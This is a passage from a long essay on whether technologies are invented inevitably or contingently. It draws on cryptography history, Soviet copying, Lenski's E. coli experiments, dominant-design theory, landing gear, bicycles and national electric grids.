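The results were probably so alike partly because mathematics offers few good options. The method needs a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. Colleagues at Stanford had already suggested both multiplying primes and raising numbers to powers, and Diffie noted in 1988 that the only systems that seemed both secure and practical were closely related. The academics also came up with the knapsack scheme, which hides a message in a sum of selected numbers. GCHQ never thought of it, but it turned out to be a poor option, as Shamir broke the original version in 1982.

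Digital signatures were a more important difference. A signature lets anyone check who wrote a message, and Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, wanted one because businesses would need to sign contracts over computer networks. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that an army has little use for signatures, because soldiers trust their chain of command and rarely deal with strangers. He goes too far when he adds that the British did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys, since Ellis begins his story with that problem. But he seems to be right about signatures, because Cocks's slides suggest that Ellis learned how to authenticate messages from Diffie and Hellman's first paper.

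GCHQ looked into using the invention but found 1970s technology inadequate. The academics published much the same mathematics and started an industry, with companies selling products based on it by about 1985.

This is about as strong as historical cases of independent invention get, but it tests only a narrow kind of contingency. Both groups had read the same number theory, used similar computers and worked in rich English-speaking countries. The case shows that neither group was necessary, though the invention could have come several years later without one of them. We can't infer from it what mathematicians from a quite different tradition would have done.

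### Soviet copies of American machines

Inventions developed in secret are not always independent. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Soviet physicists had copied the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, using plans that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to them from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. Someone who knew only the dates and the design might mistake the Soviet bomb for an excellent example of independent invention, because a closed society built it under strict secrecy.

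The Soviets also learned about the bomb without spies. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they must be building a bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima later showed the world that an atomic bomb would work.

The Soviet Union would very probably have built an atomic bomb without the stolen American plans. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved its physicists a year or two. The bomb they tested in 1949 was a copy, so it is not evidence that they would have built one on their own. In 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter than the copy and nearly twice as powerful. This second bomb is better evidence of the form an independent Soviet bomb would have taken, although by then its designers had the American plans to learn from.

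Soviet computer designers went the other way, starting with native designs and later turning to copies. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a working computer by 1951, and his later BESM-6 was a fast machine with its own instruction set. At Moscow State University, Nikolay Brusentsov built the Setun, which used digits with three possible values instead of the usual two. Like Western computers, these machines ran programs stored in electronic memory, but their designs differed from Western ones and often from one another. Programs written for one model would not run on the next.

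In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to standardise on copies of the IBM System/360, a family of American computers that could all run the same programs. It hoped to use the large stock of software already written for them. By 1980 many large Soviet computers closely resembled American ones, although Soviet engineers had been building computers in several different ways twenty years earlier. The resemblance came from copying, so it does not show that computers can be built well in only one way.

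### The same answers to different questions

Separated groups that worked on the same well-defined question often found the same answer. GCHQ and the academics both based public-key encryption on primes. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow each proved that certain puzzles are as hard as any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Such matches are easier to notice than failures to match, so they probably look more common than they are. Still, they are hard to explain unless the problem allows few answers.

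The communities differed much more in the questions they worked on. Within a few years of 1914, scientists in the two camps were writing about different subjects, and after decades apart, Soviet and American mathematicians had different specialities. GCHQ's cryptographers never asked how strangers could sign contracts digitally. What people work on depends on their teachers, budgets and employers, and these differ between communities even when the mathematics is the same.

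Over thousands of years, needs that arise almost everywhere seem to matter more. People everywhere have to eat, and rulers of large populations have to keep accounts, so the recurrence of farming and record-keeping is not surprising. It is less certain whether those records will be kept in writing or on knotted cords. For most later technology, including everything that depends on iron or machinery, there is no second isolated civilisation to compare.

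## Experiments that repeat the same starting point

Researchers can partly make up for having no second civilisation to study by starting the same process several times from the same point. They have done this with bacteria and music fans, but it is much harder with inventors. One study of mobile phone engineers comes fairly close, because the engineers all received the same technical problems at the same time and the attendance lists of their meetings are public.

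Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied 3GPP, the consortium that writes the standards for mobile networks. The working group that defines the basic radio technology held 77 meetings between January 1999 and February 2010, and 939 people from 53 firms took part. Most engineers in this field have similar training. After each meeting, every firm could read the same documents about what the standard still needed, and the firms then raced to patent solutions. Kang and Bekkers collected 14,510 related US patent applications.

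They measured sameness in two ways. First, they used a language model to compare the claims of applications filed from 2005 onwards and score each pair, with 1 for a perfect match. The scores averaged 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Pairs filed after the same meeting scored only 0.001 to 0.003 higher than other pairs, but the difference was 0.018 to 0.023 if the inventors had attended in person. Second, they checked whether a patent examiner had cited one application as grounds for rejecting the other, which happened to about 1 pair in 10,000. Filing after the same meeting added roughly 1 per 10,000, and attending in person added 1 or 2.

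Kang and Bekkers conclude that shared information leads engineers to similar inventions and that meeting in person has a stronger effect. But their study was observational. Engineers who attend the same meeting may specialise in the same problem, and might have written similar patents without ever speaking. The small effect of shared information is also hard to interpret, because all the firms were working towards one standard and nobody lacked the information for long. The study can't show what training contributes either, because everyone had much the same training.

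The attendance results still give reason to check whether similar inventions were independent. Someone who found two similar patents from rival firms might well count them as a multiple, even though the inventors had recently spent four or five days at the same meeting.

### Eight markets for the same songs

Competition between finished products is easier to rerun. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did so in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The website randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero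 downloads in each world.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose alone. The best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose alone came first in one world and 40th in another. Shares of downloads, however, were least predictable for the best songs, because a hit could be much bigger in one world than in another.

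In a first experiment, the songs appeared in a random arrangement, and in a second, the website listed them by popularity. The ordered list made success both more unequal and harder to predict. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed some of the 12,207 participants in a market a false ranking, with the least popular songs at the top. For most songs, the false popularity then became real, although the very best ones eventually regained their popularity.

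All 48 songs existed before the first visitor arrived, so these experiments are evidence about adoption, not invention. The results challenge the claim that the winning design had to win, but a determinist can accept them all and still believe that each invention was bound to be made.

Even for adoption, findings about songs apply only imperfectly to machines. A factory owner can measure how much coal an engine burns, so a good engine's success should be easier to predict than a good song's. But listeners could download as many songs as they liked, while the owner probably buys one engine and needs other people to stock its spare parts. He therefore has a stronger reason to choose what others choose, which is one way lock-in begins.

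Salganik and colleagues also point out that when people can see what others choose, they seem to agree more about what is good, so success looks predictable in retrospect. Someone who knew only one of the eight worlds could easily conclude that its most popular song was the best, and historians of technology are in a similar position because they know only one world.

### Gould, Conway Morris and the tape of life

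Biologists have argued about replaying history for longer than sociologists have. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and replaying it. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again, even in a million replays, and regretted that nobody could do the experiment.

Gould's best-known opponent is Simon Conway Morris, who helped describe the fossils that Gould's book was about. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that evolution has surprisingly few workable options and repeatedly produces the same ones. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the group of dinosaurs that includes the ancestors of birds. The poisonous frogs of Madagascar closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of tropical America but evolved separately.

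Conway Morris's examples have the same weakness as a list of multiple inventions, since he doesn't count the cases in which evolution did not repeat itself. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) gives an example of different solutions to one problem. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both live by digging grubs out of dead wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger.

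Richard Lenski began the closest thing to Gould's experiment in February 1988, with twelve flasks of practically identical *E. coli* bacteria. Every day, he or a colleague moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask, where it multiplies a hundredfold over six to seven generations. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample that it can later revive. The populations had reached 82,500 generations by November 2025, according to *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025).

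All twelve populations became much fitter, meaning they outcompete their ancestor in the flask. They also grow faster and have larger cells. The mutations responsible often affect the same genes but rarely make the same change to the DNA. Whether the bacteria count as alike therefore depends on the level of description, as with Edison's lamp and its rivals. Populations that do about equally well on glucose can also perform very differently on other foods.

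### The population that ate citrate

The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, one population began to eat it and grew several times larger. The other eleven would have benefited just as much, but more than twenty years later none of them had begun to eat citrate, as Minnich and Hovde (2025) confirm in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*.

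The change had two likely explanations. It may have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any flask, or it may have needed earlier mutations that this population happened to have. To test this, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, revived frozen bacteria from various points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. If a single rare mutation had been enough, bacteria from every period should have been equally likely to produce citrate eaters.

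Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability to eat citrate. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that no citrate eaters appeared among 8.4 trillion cells grown from the original ancestor. The later bacteria evidently carried at least one mutation that made the change more likely. The first citrate eaters got little benefit from the new food, so if they had appeared while better glucose eaters were still taking over the flask, competition would have wiped them out before they could improve.

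An outcome can depend on earlier steps without being a matter of luck. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* describes populations that kept acquiring the same mutations, even though many of these helped only after others had occurred. If the earlier steps are likely, the later ones will be too. Determinists picture the path from lens grinding to the telescope this way. Citrate use is different because the earlier steps occurred in one population and apparently not in the rest.

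Conway Morris accepts that this was a fluke but calls it "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can use citrate anyway. Even *E. coli* sometimes can in the wild, when it carries a plasmid with the necessary gene. This is a good answer to the question of whether some microbe would have found a way to eat citrate, but not to whether a particular population would, since eleven of the populations never did. Similarly, a device that somebody was bound to invent may not have been bound to appear in any particular firm or country.

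Plasmids also support Conway Morris's case less than they seem to, because bacteria can pass these small loops of DNA to one another. A bacterium that acquires a citrate plasmid has copied the ability to eat citrate rather than evolved it independently. He notes at least two distinct types of citrate plasmid, which may have originated separately, but that doesn't make each bacterium carrying one a separate case. Lenski's populations couldn't acquire the ability this way. If they could have traded genes, all twelve might have been eating citrate soon after the first one did, and anyone who arrived later would have thought it inevitable. Inventors often trade ideas, so inventions that appear in several places may seem inevitable for the same reason.

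### Evolution with a goal

Minnich and Hovde doubt that citrate use was contingent at all. When they fed a different strain of *E. coli* only citrate, citrate eaters appeared within 12 to 100 generations. The strain also evolved citrate use when they kept the glucose but moved the bacteria to fresh flasks weekly instead of daily, which left them longer with only citrate to eat. They attribute Lenski's long wait to a gene that was already broken in his strain, and think all twelve of his populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if he had used theirs.

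They may be right about the other strain, but if so, the result depended on which strain Lenski happened to choose in 1988, which is also a contingency. Their experiment also doesn't overturn the results of the replays, in which the later bacteria from Lenski's strain produced citrate eaters and the early ones did not.

For technology, the speed of their result matters more than the dispute. Bacteria with nothing else to eat are in a position more like that of inventors who know what they want. In Lenski's flasks, selection can't preserve a mutation just because it will be useful in 10,000 generations. People can work for years on something that is no use until it is finished, as GCHQ's cryptographers did between Ellis's proof and Cocks's method. An invention that needs several steps that are useless on their own should therefore depend much less on luck when people are looking for it. Lenski's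 flasks are a better comparison for inventions nobody is looking for, such as the maser in 1940.

But foresight doesn't always make outcomes more alike. Blount and colleagues remark that natural selection, which pushes evolution towards repeatable results, has no clear equivalent in human history. Technology may be a partial exception, because engineers and customers test machines and drop the ones that do badly. But they decide what counts as doing badly, and they can change their minds. The racer and the angler disagreed about what made a good motorboat. In Lenski's experiment, by contrast, the test is always which bacteria leave the most descendants in the flask.

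A design that is behind at first may also have more room to improve. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually beat another that had been fitter early on. When biologists replayed the contest from frozen samples, the winning lineage was more likely to acquire large improvements. This gives some support to the constructivist argument that people may abandon a good technology too early. But the lineage also did well in the replays, so its original win wasn't just luck. An inventor might recognise the better prospect and keep funding it, or run out of money before it improves.

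All these replays begin with the same ancestor. To see how much a shared past matters, another team took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations and moved them to a different sugar, maltose. At first some did much better than others, but after 1,000 generations on maltose they were similarly fit. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments and found that such convergence tends to weaken the longer populations have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed.

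If technology works similarly, it is less surprising that Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus than that the Maya and the Babylonians both came to use a zero.

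## Why competing designs become alike

In 1900, American factories made 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. By the late 1920s, almost every new car ran on petrol. The petrol car had become the dominant design, the configuration that most producers in an industry adopt after a period of competing variants. This differs from a multiple because the carmakers started with different inventions and ended up with the same one. It is a case of convergent design, in which separate developers arrive at similar technical solutions.

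Early car makers copied one another, and each new petrol station made petrol cars more convenient relative to steam and electric ones. This could explain why petrol won, but so could the determinist's claim that petrol was the best way to power a car. Only the determinist's explanation implies that car makers who had never heard of one another would have made the same choice.

### How industries settle on one design

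The management scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback made the idea of a dominant design well known in *Patterns of Industrial Innovation* (1978). In a young industry, they argued, firms compete by offering different features, because neither they nor their customers yet know what the product should be like. Once a dominant design appears, firms compete mainly on price. They buy specialised machinery to make the product cheaply, and this machinery would lose much of its value if the design changed. One of their examples is the Douglas DC-3, an airliner of the mid-1930s that succeeded by combining features already proven in earlier aircraft. It was cheap to run, though it was neither the largest nor the fastest aircraft of its day.

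Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman tested the idea in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), using the histories of cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. They identified breakthroughs, such as the rotary kiln for making cement, and looked at which designs producers adopted afterwards. They called a design dominant if it, or a narrow range of similar designs, took more than half of new sales or installations and kept that share for at least four years. A single standard generally followed a breakthrough, except where patents were important. The first version of a breakthrough never became the standard, and the version that did was behind the most advanced technology of its time.

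The winner was never the most advanced design, but it could still have been the best purchase, because buyers also care about price and reliability. The exception for patents suggests that copying was part of the reason producers converged, since a patent stops rivals from copying but doesn't change the chemistry of cement. This isn't conclusive, because a patent also stops rivals from using designs they would have reached on their own.

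Three industries are a small sample, and researchers can choose how narrow "a narrow range" of designs must be. In *Toward a Systematic Framework for Research on Dominant Designs* (2006), Johann Peter Murmann and Koen Frenken tried to settle what competing products must have in common. Like Clark, they treat a product as a hierarchy, and allow for a dominant design at each level, from the whole product down to a single component. To decide which parts matter most, they borrow the term pleiotropy from genetics, where it means that one gene affects several traits. A car's engine affects its speed, range, noise, weight and price, while its door handles affect very little. By their definition, an industry has a dominant design when most products use the same technology for the parts that affect many functions.

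Murmann and Frenken expect parts such as a car's engine to change less often than parts such as its door handles, because a new engine that improves one function will probably make another worse. Their framework is not an empirical finding, but it gives a reason to compare cars by their engines rather than their door handles.

### Constraint, imitation and lock-in

Physical constraints make designs alike when only a few designs work well. Bridge builders hang very long spans from cables because a simple beam of that length would collapse under its own weight. If constraint is the cause, developers who cannot see one another's work should still arrive at similar designs, provided they want the same thing.

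A firm can imitate a rival by copying its product, hiring its engineers or reading about its methods. The Soviet copies of IBM's computers are an extreme example. If imitation is the only reason designs become alike, developers who cannot see one another's work should produce different designs. Those designs might still share features copied from an older product, much as Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria share an ancestor.

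Lock-in is the persistence of a design because earlier adoption makes switching difficult, whether or not the design is the best one. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained it with an urn that holds one red ball and one white ball, each representing an early user of a different design. Every new customer draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Arthur and two mathematicians, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, also studied urns in which the more common colour gets more than its proportional share of draws, as might happen when a popular machine is easier to get repaired. For example, the chance of drawing each colour could be proportional to the square of its number. If the first customer then draws red, the urn holds two red balls and one white,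 and the next customer has a 4 in 5 chance of drawing red. In the long run one design takes practically the whole market, even though the two are equally good, and about 54 per cent of the time every later customer makes the same choice as the first.

If lock-in is the cause, developers selling to the same customers may end up with the same design even if they never see each other's work, because the design has to fit equipment the customers already own. Separate markets should each settle on one design, but not necessarily the same one. Two of Arthur's urns would match only half the time. Railways are a good example, since a line gains a lot by matching its neighbour's track and much less from any particular width. Most of western Europe uses a gauge of 1,435 millimetres, but Russia's main lines use 1,520 and most of Spain's older ones use 1,668.

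Economists disagree about how often lock-in has preserved a worse design. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that there was little good evidence that the QWERTY keyboard, the usual example, is inferior. They may well be right, but an outcome is contingent if another design could have won, even one that was no better.

### The number of good designs

How tightly physics constrains a design depends partly on how much the design's parts affect one another. Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model to study such interactions in biology. In the model, a design has N parts, each with two options. How well a part works depends on its own option and those of K other parts. The modeller assigns these scores at random, and the design's score is the average across its parts.

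When K is zero, the parts do not interact, so each part has one best option whatever the others are like. Designers who change one part at a time and keep every improvement will therefore all reach the same best design, even if they work in isolation.

At the other extreme, every part interacts with every other, so changing one part changes how well all of them work. A designer may then get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no single change can improve. A design with ten parts has ten neighbours that differ from it in one part. Since the scores are random, each of these eleven designs is equally likely to be the best, so a design has a 1 in 11 chance of beating all its neighbours. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible designs, which makes the expected number of local optima 1,024 / 11, or about 93. For N parts the formula is

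2^N / (N + 1)

The designers in sealed rooms would now mostly produce different machines, each stopping when no small change helped. If they could then compare scores, they would all copy the best machine. Anyone who arrived later would see ten identical designs, as in the easy case, and could not tell whether there had been one good design or 93.

The expected number of local optima also depends on how many parts designers can change at once. If they can change up to two, a design has to beat 55 others instead of ten to be a local optimum, and the expected number falls to about 18. If they can change up to three, it falls to about six. Isolated developers' designs should therefore become more alike as the developers get better at testing whole designs, even if the physics stays the same.

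Most real machines are between these extremes, and their parts don't work well or badly at random. The NK model also takes the scores as given, which a constructivist disputes. The racer and the angler, who judged the same motorboat differently, would each have their own scores and possibly their own best boat.

### Retractable landing gear

An aircraft's wheels slow it down in the air. Around 1930, some American designers began to build aircraft with wheels that folded away, which added weight, expense and machinery that could jam. Others left the wheels fixed but enclosed them and their struts in smooth covers. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, studied this choice in *The Retractable Airplane Landing Gear and the Northrop "Anomaly"* (1994).

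The anomaly was John Northrop, one of the best designers of the time, who kept using fixed wheels on his fast aircraft for several years after Boeing and Lockheed had begun to retract theirs. Retractable wheels eventually became standard, but in 1930 his choice did not look like a mistake. His fixed-wheel Alpha of that year was faster than Boeing's Monomail, which had retractable wheels, though the Monomail was also larger. His later Gamma and Delta, with covered fixed wheels, were fast too.

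Vincenti describes the designers' choices as blind variation followed by selection. He calls the variation blind because the designers, though they had good reasons for their choices, could not know which solution would turn out better. That depended on how fast aircraft would become.

Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it rises with the cube. If a pair of covered wheels takes 20 horsepower to push through the air at 150 miles per hour, it will take about 47 at 200 miles per hour and 160 at 300. The machinery for retracting the wheels weighs the same at any speed, so it might not be worth carrying at 150 miles per hour but almost certainly would be at 300. As engines and wings improved during the 1930s, more aircraft became fast enough to justify the extra weight. Northrop's company switched too, from fixed wheels on its A-17 attack aircraft to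 retractable ones on the A-17A, which followed in 1936.

This is good evidence for constraint, even though the designers were not isolated. They could inspect one another's aircraft, but Northrop kept using fixed wheels for years after he could have copied his rivals, so imitation alone doesn't explain why he changed when he did. Lock-in doesn't explain the change either, because it would have favored fixed wheels, which had been standard since the early days of flight and which mechanics everywhere knew how to maintain. The case also shows that an outcome can be unpredictable to the people involved without being very contingent. Northrop could not have known in 1930 that retractable wheels would win, but it is hard to see another outcome once aircraft became much faster.

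Slower aircraft fit the same explanation. The Cessna 172, a private aircraft that cruises at about 140 miles per hour, has fixed wheels. If retractable wheels had spread merely as a fashion, slow aircraft would have been more likely to get them too. The Cirrus SR22 fits less well. It also has fixed wheels, with smooth covers, but it cruises at over 200 miles per hour, about as fast as a DC-3. Its buyers pay for their own maintenance and insurance, and some of them might forget to lower retractable wheels before landing. Physics determines how much power fixed wheels waste at that speed, but the choice of wheels also depends on how much owners will pay to save it. In the 1930s the most important customers were airlines and air forces, which wanted speed and could afford trained crews.

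### The safety bicycle

The usual bicycle of the 1870s, the high-wheeler, had a very large front wheel with pedals attached directly to it. By the end of the century, most bicycles looked much as they do now. Pinch and Bijker used this change to illustrate constructivism.

On their account, athletic young men liked the high-wheeler because it was fast and riding it took nerve. To many women and older men it was dangerous, and a woman in a long skirt could hardly ride it at all. Each group's problems encouraged different machines, including tricycles, high-wheelers with the small wheel in front, and Harry Lawson's low bicycle of 1879, which had a chain to the rear wheel and sold badly. According to Rosen's summary in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the design took nineteen years to settle on low wheels, rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. People then took these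 features for granted as the essential parts of a bicycle.

According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes, John Boyd Dunlop considered his air tyre of 1888 the best solution to vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and difficult to engineer, and racing cyclists were not worried about vibration. They accepted it once they saw that it made bicycles faster. The dispute ended because people had redefined the problem the tyre solved, from vibration to speed. UMSL contrasts this with rhetorical closure, in which makers simply announce that they have solved a problem, for instance by advertising how safe a bicycle is. Air tyres were widely used on bicycles by 1895, according to a reference page from EPFL, a Swiss technical university.

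On a high-wheeler, each turn of the pedals turns the wheel once, so a wheel 54 inches across carries the rider about 4.3 metres. A faster high-wheeler needs a bigger wheel, but the length of the rider's legs limits how big the wheel can be. With a chain and a pedal sprocket that has twice as many teeth as the wheel sprocket, a 27-inch wheel covers the same distance per turn of the pedals.

The low bicycle was also objectively safer, though athletic young men may have enjoyed the danger of the high-wheeler. A bicycle tips forward if the rider brakes too hard. The limit, as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity, is the horizontal distance from the front wheel's point of contact back to the centre of mass, divided by the height of the centre of mass. For a high-wheeler, with rough figures of 0.3 and 1.5 metres, the limit is a fifth. For a low bicycle, with 0.6 and 1.1 metres, it is more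 than half.

The parts of a bicycle interact, as in the harder version of the NK model. Shrinking a high-wheeler's large wheel without adding a chain makes it slower, and adding a chain that doubles the gear without shrinking the wheel makes it too hard to pedal. The two changes work only together, so the high-wheeler was something like a local optimum, which may help explain why it lasted as long as it did.

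Its one other advantage was that a large wheel rolls more smoothly over a rough road, but the air tyre largely removed this advantage. Hallett explains in *Pressure Drop* that compressed air springs back without losing energy, but the rubber and threads of a tyre do not, so a very soft tyre wastes energy as it flexes. A hard tyre wastes energy on a bad road by shaking the bicycle and its rider. An air tyre will therefore be faster if it saves more energy by reducing vibration than it loses by flexing. If this is why air tyres were faster, vibration and speed were never really separate problems, and the racers had discovered that they shared Dunlop's problem rather than redefined it. In a well-known story about his first experiments, Dunlop rolled an air-tyred wheel and a solid-tyred one across a yard and saw that the air-tyred wheel went further, which suggests that he had some interest in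 easy rolling from the start.

Experiments could help decide between these accounts. Someone could ride bicycles of the period, with solid tyres and with air tyres, over the kinds of surface used for racing in 1889, and measure the rider's power. If air tyres are clearly faster, the race results explain most of the racers' change of mind. If the difference is too small for racers to have noticed, the constructivists' account becomes much more plausible.

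A race in 1885 suggests that the low bicycle was already fast before the air tyre arrived in 1888. The makers of the Rover, a low bicycle with a chain, organised the 100-mile race, and one of their riders set a record in it. It was a publicity event, so it is not a fair comparison of designs, but it is some evidence against the view that low bicycles needed the air tyre to win over fast riders.

Cyclists can hold wrong beliefs about speed for a long time, which favours the constructivist. *Science was telling us wider tyres were faster*, a Cycling Weekly column, recalls that cyclists rejected this finding because wide tyres looked and felt slow. Narrow tyres vibrated at speed, which riders took as a sign that the bicycle was coming alive. The columnist now admits that modern tyres are better in every measurable respect. Riders' perceptions delayed the adoption of wider tyres but did not prevent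 it.

A stronger example for the constructivist is the recumbent bicycle, on which the rider leans back with feet forward and so meets less air resistance. In 1933 Francis Faure rode one farther in an hour than anyone had on an upright bicycle. The following year, the international governing body of cycling excluded recumbents from its races. If speed alone had decided what racers rode, they would probably be riding recumbents now, as they do in contests that allow any human-powered vehicle. People could still ride recumbents to work, but few did. Recumbents are hard for drivers to see and awkward on hills, but people may also have wanted to ride what racers rode.

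The engineering account seems to better explain why the high-wheeler lost. The constructivist account better explains why the upright bicycle has remained the standard for racing, and it identifies the people whose approval the new design needed. Different makers ended up with nearly the same bicycle, but this is weak evidence for either account, because many of them worked in Coventry and could easily look at each other's machines.

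### When convergence is evidence against contingency

Convergence is evidence against contingency only if we can rule out imitation and lock-in. Suppose four firms choose between two equally good designs. If they choose independently, all four will agree one time in eight, but if three of them copy the first, they will always agree. Four matching products therefore count as four observations only if no firm copied another. Otherwise they may count as only one.

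Secrecy and dated records are the best way to rule out imitation, as with the cryptographers at GCHQ and at Stanford. Useless details can also reveal copying. Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch copyists, because a rival who had surveyed the town independently would never have drawn them. Likewise, if two machines share a pointless bracket, it was probably copied. A shared efficient valve is weaker evidence of copying, because separate inventors may each have arrived at it for its efficiency.

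One can exclude lock-in by looking at what developers chose before anyone had invested much in the result, or by comparing markets whose products don't need to be compatible with each other. A head start is also unlikely to explain the success of a design that replaced an established one, as retractable wheels did. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water as coolant, but many countries bought or licensed American designs, so this is weak evidence that one design is best. Similar AI architectures are also weak evidence when their developers read the same papers before choosing them.

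A case that fails these tests is not evidence for contingency either, because people often copy a design they would have reached on their own a few years later.

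## How countries built different systems from the same technology

Edison's company opened a power station in London early in 1882, several months before its better-known station in New York. Thirty years later, London had dozens of small, incompatible electricity systems, while Berlin and Chicago each relied on a few large stations. Engineers in all three cities could buy the same generators and transformers and read the same journals, so technical knowledge cannot explain the difference.

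In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes traced the differences between countries' electric power systems to law, politics and geography. He described these as national styles, or lasting differences in how countries or regions build a system from the same basic technology. The main weakness of convergent design as evidence is that copying can also make two systems alike. Comparing styles avoids this problem because copying can't explain why engineers with the same knowledge built different systems.

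### Three cities with the same machines

By Hughes's count, Greater London had 65 electricity utilities in 1913, with 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. (Frequency is the number of cycles an alternating current completes each second.) The average station could produce about 5 megawatts. Samuel Insull's utility in Chicago had installed a single turbine with that capacity in 1903.

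A utility spends most of its money on equipment, so its cost per kilowatt-hour depends on how steadily customers use that equipment. A station that sells only evening lighting might run at 20 per cent of its capacity on average, so it has to recover the cost of each kilowatt of equipment from about 1,750 kilowatt-hours a year. If daytime use by trams and factories raises the average to 40 per cent, the equipment cost per kilowatt-hour halves. Insull therefore bought up neighbouring companies, cut his prices and looked for customers of every kind, including ordinary households. The Berlin utility concentrated on factories and transport, while London's companies sold expensive lighting to hotels, public buildings and the rich.

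London's companies could hardly have copied Insull, because the Electric Lighting Act of 1882 provided for local franchises and let the local authority buy out a private company after 21 years. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888, but the franchises remained small. In 1905 the engineer Charles Merz supported a bill that would have unified much of London's supply, but it failed. Berlin's city government let one company lay its cables under the streets in return for a share of the revenue and some control over its terms.

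According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), Hughes thought London's fragmented electricity supply held back its industry while Chicago's output grew rapidly. The fragmentation may have had that effect, but Chicago was growing rapidly for many other reasons.

In his chapter titles, Hughes attributes Chicago's system to the "dominance of technology" and London's to the "primacy of politics". Spinuzzi (2004), in a review on his blog, objects that technology and politics can't be separated like this. He seems to be right, at least about Chicago. Insull could build one large system only because politicians allowed a private company to absorb its rivals, and he campaigned for state regulation partly to protect the resulting monopoly. Politics mattered as much in Chicago as in London, but its role is easier to overlook in Chicago because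 political conditions there suited large power stations.

Electricity systems could also differ within a country. In north-east England, under the same Acts of Parliament as London, Merz's utility supplied shipyards, mines and railways from one of the largest integrated systems in Europe. British law made a fragmented system like London's likely, but London developed one because it also had many local authorities and few big industrial customers.

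### What the grids came to share

By the First World War, Britain had about 600 independent power stations. *The UK generation, transmission and distribution system* describes the 1926 plan to link the 126 largest and most efficient stations by high-voltage lines and standardise the frequency at 50 hertz. The government nationalised the industry in 1948, and its high-voltage Supergrid eventually ran from northern Scotland to south-western England (University of Guelph, 2024). In France, private companies also supplied electricity at various frequencies and voltages until the state merged them into one utility in 1946. Most industrial countries ended up with large alternating-current grids.

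Physics explains much of this. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current to a tenth and the losses in the wires to a hundredth, and a transformer can change the voltage of alternating current cheaply. Linking stations also saves equipment, because ten isolated stations each need a spare generator, while ten linked stations can share two or three. The advantage of alternating current also depends on what engineers know how to build. They now have electronic converters and often prefer direct current for very long lines and undersea cables.

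Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, argues that British planners wanted a grid to keep factories running through air raids, strikes and sabotage, as well as to save money, because a network with many routes is hard to cut. If so, Hughes's emphasis on economic efficiency is incomplete, but the case for convergence is stronger, because countries had reason to build a grid whether they wanted cheap power or feared air raids.

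Around 1890, engineers at Westinghouse settled on 60 hertz and engineers at AEG, the German manufacturer, settled on 50. Early systems had used frequencies from about 25 to 133 hertz. Low frequencies make lamps flicker visibly and high ones cause larger voltage drops on long lines, but 50 and 60 hertz work about equally well. A transformer for 60 hertz needs about a sixth less iron, a real advantage but far too small to justify converting a country from 50 hertz.

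Japan still uses both 50 and 60 hertz because in the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators and Osaka bought American ones. After the 2011 earthquake shut down reactors in the east, utilities in the west could send only about a gigawatt east because the frequency converters could handle no more. Household voltages have also stayed different, at about 120 volts in North America and 230 in Europe. Ownership has stayed different too, with private companies supplying most Americans and the French state owning the country's main utility.

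### The French reactor

Nuclear engineers had fewer options. When a uranium atom splits, it releases fast neutrons, and most power reactors contain a moderator to slow them so they can split more atoms. A coolant carries off the heat. Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, can do both jobs, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains more of the kind that splits easily. Natural uranium works only with a moderator that absorbs fewer neutrons, such as graphite or heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron.

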